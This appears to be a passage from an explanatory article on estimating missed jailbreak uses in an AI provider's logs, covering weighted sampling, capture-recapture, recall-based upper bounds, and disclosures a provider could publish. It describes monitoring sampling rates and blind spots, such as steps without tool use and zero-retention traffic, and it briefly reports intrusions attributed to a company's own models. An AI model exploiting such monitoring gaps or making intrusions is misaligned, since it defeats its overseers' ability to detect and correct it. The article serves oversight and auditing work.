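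This check has almost no power to detect missed uses of a rare technique. If the detector had missed all 200 uses, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would still have had a 99.4% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would have to read 1.5 million conversations to bring the upper bound down to 200 missed uses, which would take about 50,000 hours at two minutes per conversation. A language model could read that many, but the bound would then cover only the uses that the model recognises.

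Reviewers are more likely to find missed uses if they read a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious. Suppose 100,000 conversations scored just below the detector's threshold, and reviewers read 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 99.8 million. They weight each use they find by one divided by its chance of selection, so a use from the near-threshold group counts as 50. If they found two there, they would estimate that the group contains 100 missed uses. A plain random sample of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly have found none of them.

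Reading only 1,000 conversations from the other group makes the estimate for that group less precise. The upper bound on missed uses there rises to about 300,000, and a single find would represent nearly 100,000 uses. Weighted sampling therefore works if missed uses look at least slightly suspicious to the detector, but a jailbreak that resembles ordinary work may not.

The method also requires every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Thezvi describes internal monitoring in which Anthropic samples 25% of coding-agent activity where the model might take an action with real consequences, 0.2% of certain other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. Thezvi objected to leaving out steps in which the model uses no tools, arguing that no zone should be entirely safe from monitoring. Leaving them out is also a statistical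 problem, because weighting can't correct for records that had no chance of being selected.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. A provider can do something similar with two searches. If the searches find *a* and *b* confirmed uses and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

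N = a × b / m

Suppose a search of prompts finds 150 uses of a jailbreak, a search of replies finds 120, and 90 of these uses turn up in both searches. The estimated total number of uses is 150 × 120 / 90 = 200. Together the searches found 180 different uses, so they missed about 20.

The formula assumes that being found by one search doesn't change a use's chance of being found by the other. It also needs a fixed archive and reviewers who confirm uses correctly. The independence assumption usually fails in a way that makes the searches look more complete than they are, because some uses are easy for any method to find. Suppose 140 of the 200 uses copy a well-known prompt and each search finds 90% of them, while the other 60 are early forms and each search finds 10%. Each search then finds 132 uses, with 114 in common, and the formula gives a total of 153. The provider has found 150 different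 uses, so it would conclude that it missed three when it actually missed 50.

Searches that specialise in different forms of the technique overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. If neither search finds anything, the formula gives no estimate.

### What a provider can claim after finding nothing

An empty search is strong evidence that a jailbreak was not used only if the search would probably have found a use. If each use has an independent chance *r* of being found (the search's recall), the search misses all *N* uses with probability (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. After an empty search, the 95% upper bound on the number of uses is one with 90% recall, four with 50% recall and 28 with 10% recall.

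The *r* in this formula must account for the whole procedure. If the provider kept only 60% of its traffic in searchable form, because some customers had zero data retention, and the search finds half of the uses in that traffic, *r* is 30% and the bound is eight uses. If reviewers read only a tenth of the flagged conversations, *r* falls to 3%. The calculation also assumes that uses were as common in the unsearched traffic as in the searched traffic, but an attacker may well have preferred an account that left no record.

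Misses also come in clusters. If one person used the same unusual wording 40 times, a search is likely to find all 40 uses or none. The bound is then a better guide to how many separate users or wordings remain than to how many conversations do.

Anthropic reported finding almost nothing when it searched for misuse during the eleven months its biological-weapons filters were off on contractor platforms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that the setting responsible had also stopped flagged traffic from being recorded, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. These contained 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message those people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 from exercises in which contractors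 deliberately tried to elicit harmful replies. Anthropic reviewed the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The search had unusually complete coverage, but it examined only what people wrote, so it could have missed a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking message. More of the exercise transcripts also deserved reading. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired for such a role, and even if a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains nothing concerning, about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning.

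Anthropic's search for intrusions by its own models shows how quickly a negative finding can become outdated. Anthropic presented its July findings as its current understanding and, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the earliest intrusion in April 2026. Records it had overlooked moved that date to January. Anthropic then ran a wider search, which found all four known cases again. That is reassuring, but four cases alone support only the claim that the search's recall is at least about 47%, and the search may find known cases more easily than unknown ones.

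After an empty search, then, a provider may say that it found no use in the records it examined, and how many uses the search could have missed. It may not say that nobody used the technique. For outsiders to judge the claim, it should publish four things with it:

- The period covered, including the date of the oldest surviving record.
- The share of that period's traffic that it searched, with the products and customers it left out.
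- The detector it tested, with the kinds of example in the test and the share of flagged conversations that people read.
- The estimated recall of the whole procedure, with its range of uncertainty and a separate figure for forms of the technique that the detector had not been trained on.

A provider can publish all of this without revealing the prompts or the detector's rules. A low recall figure might encourage attackers, but it would also keep customers from treating an empty search as proof that no jailbreak occurred.
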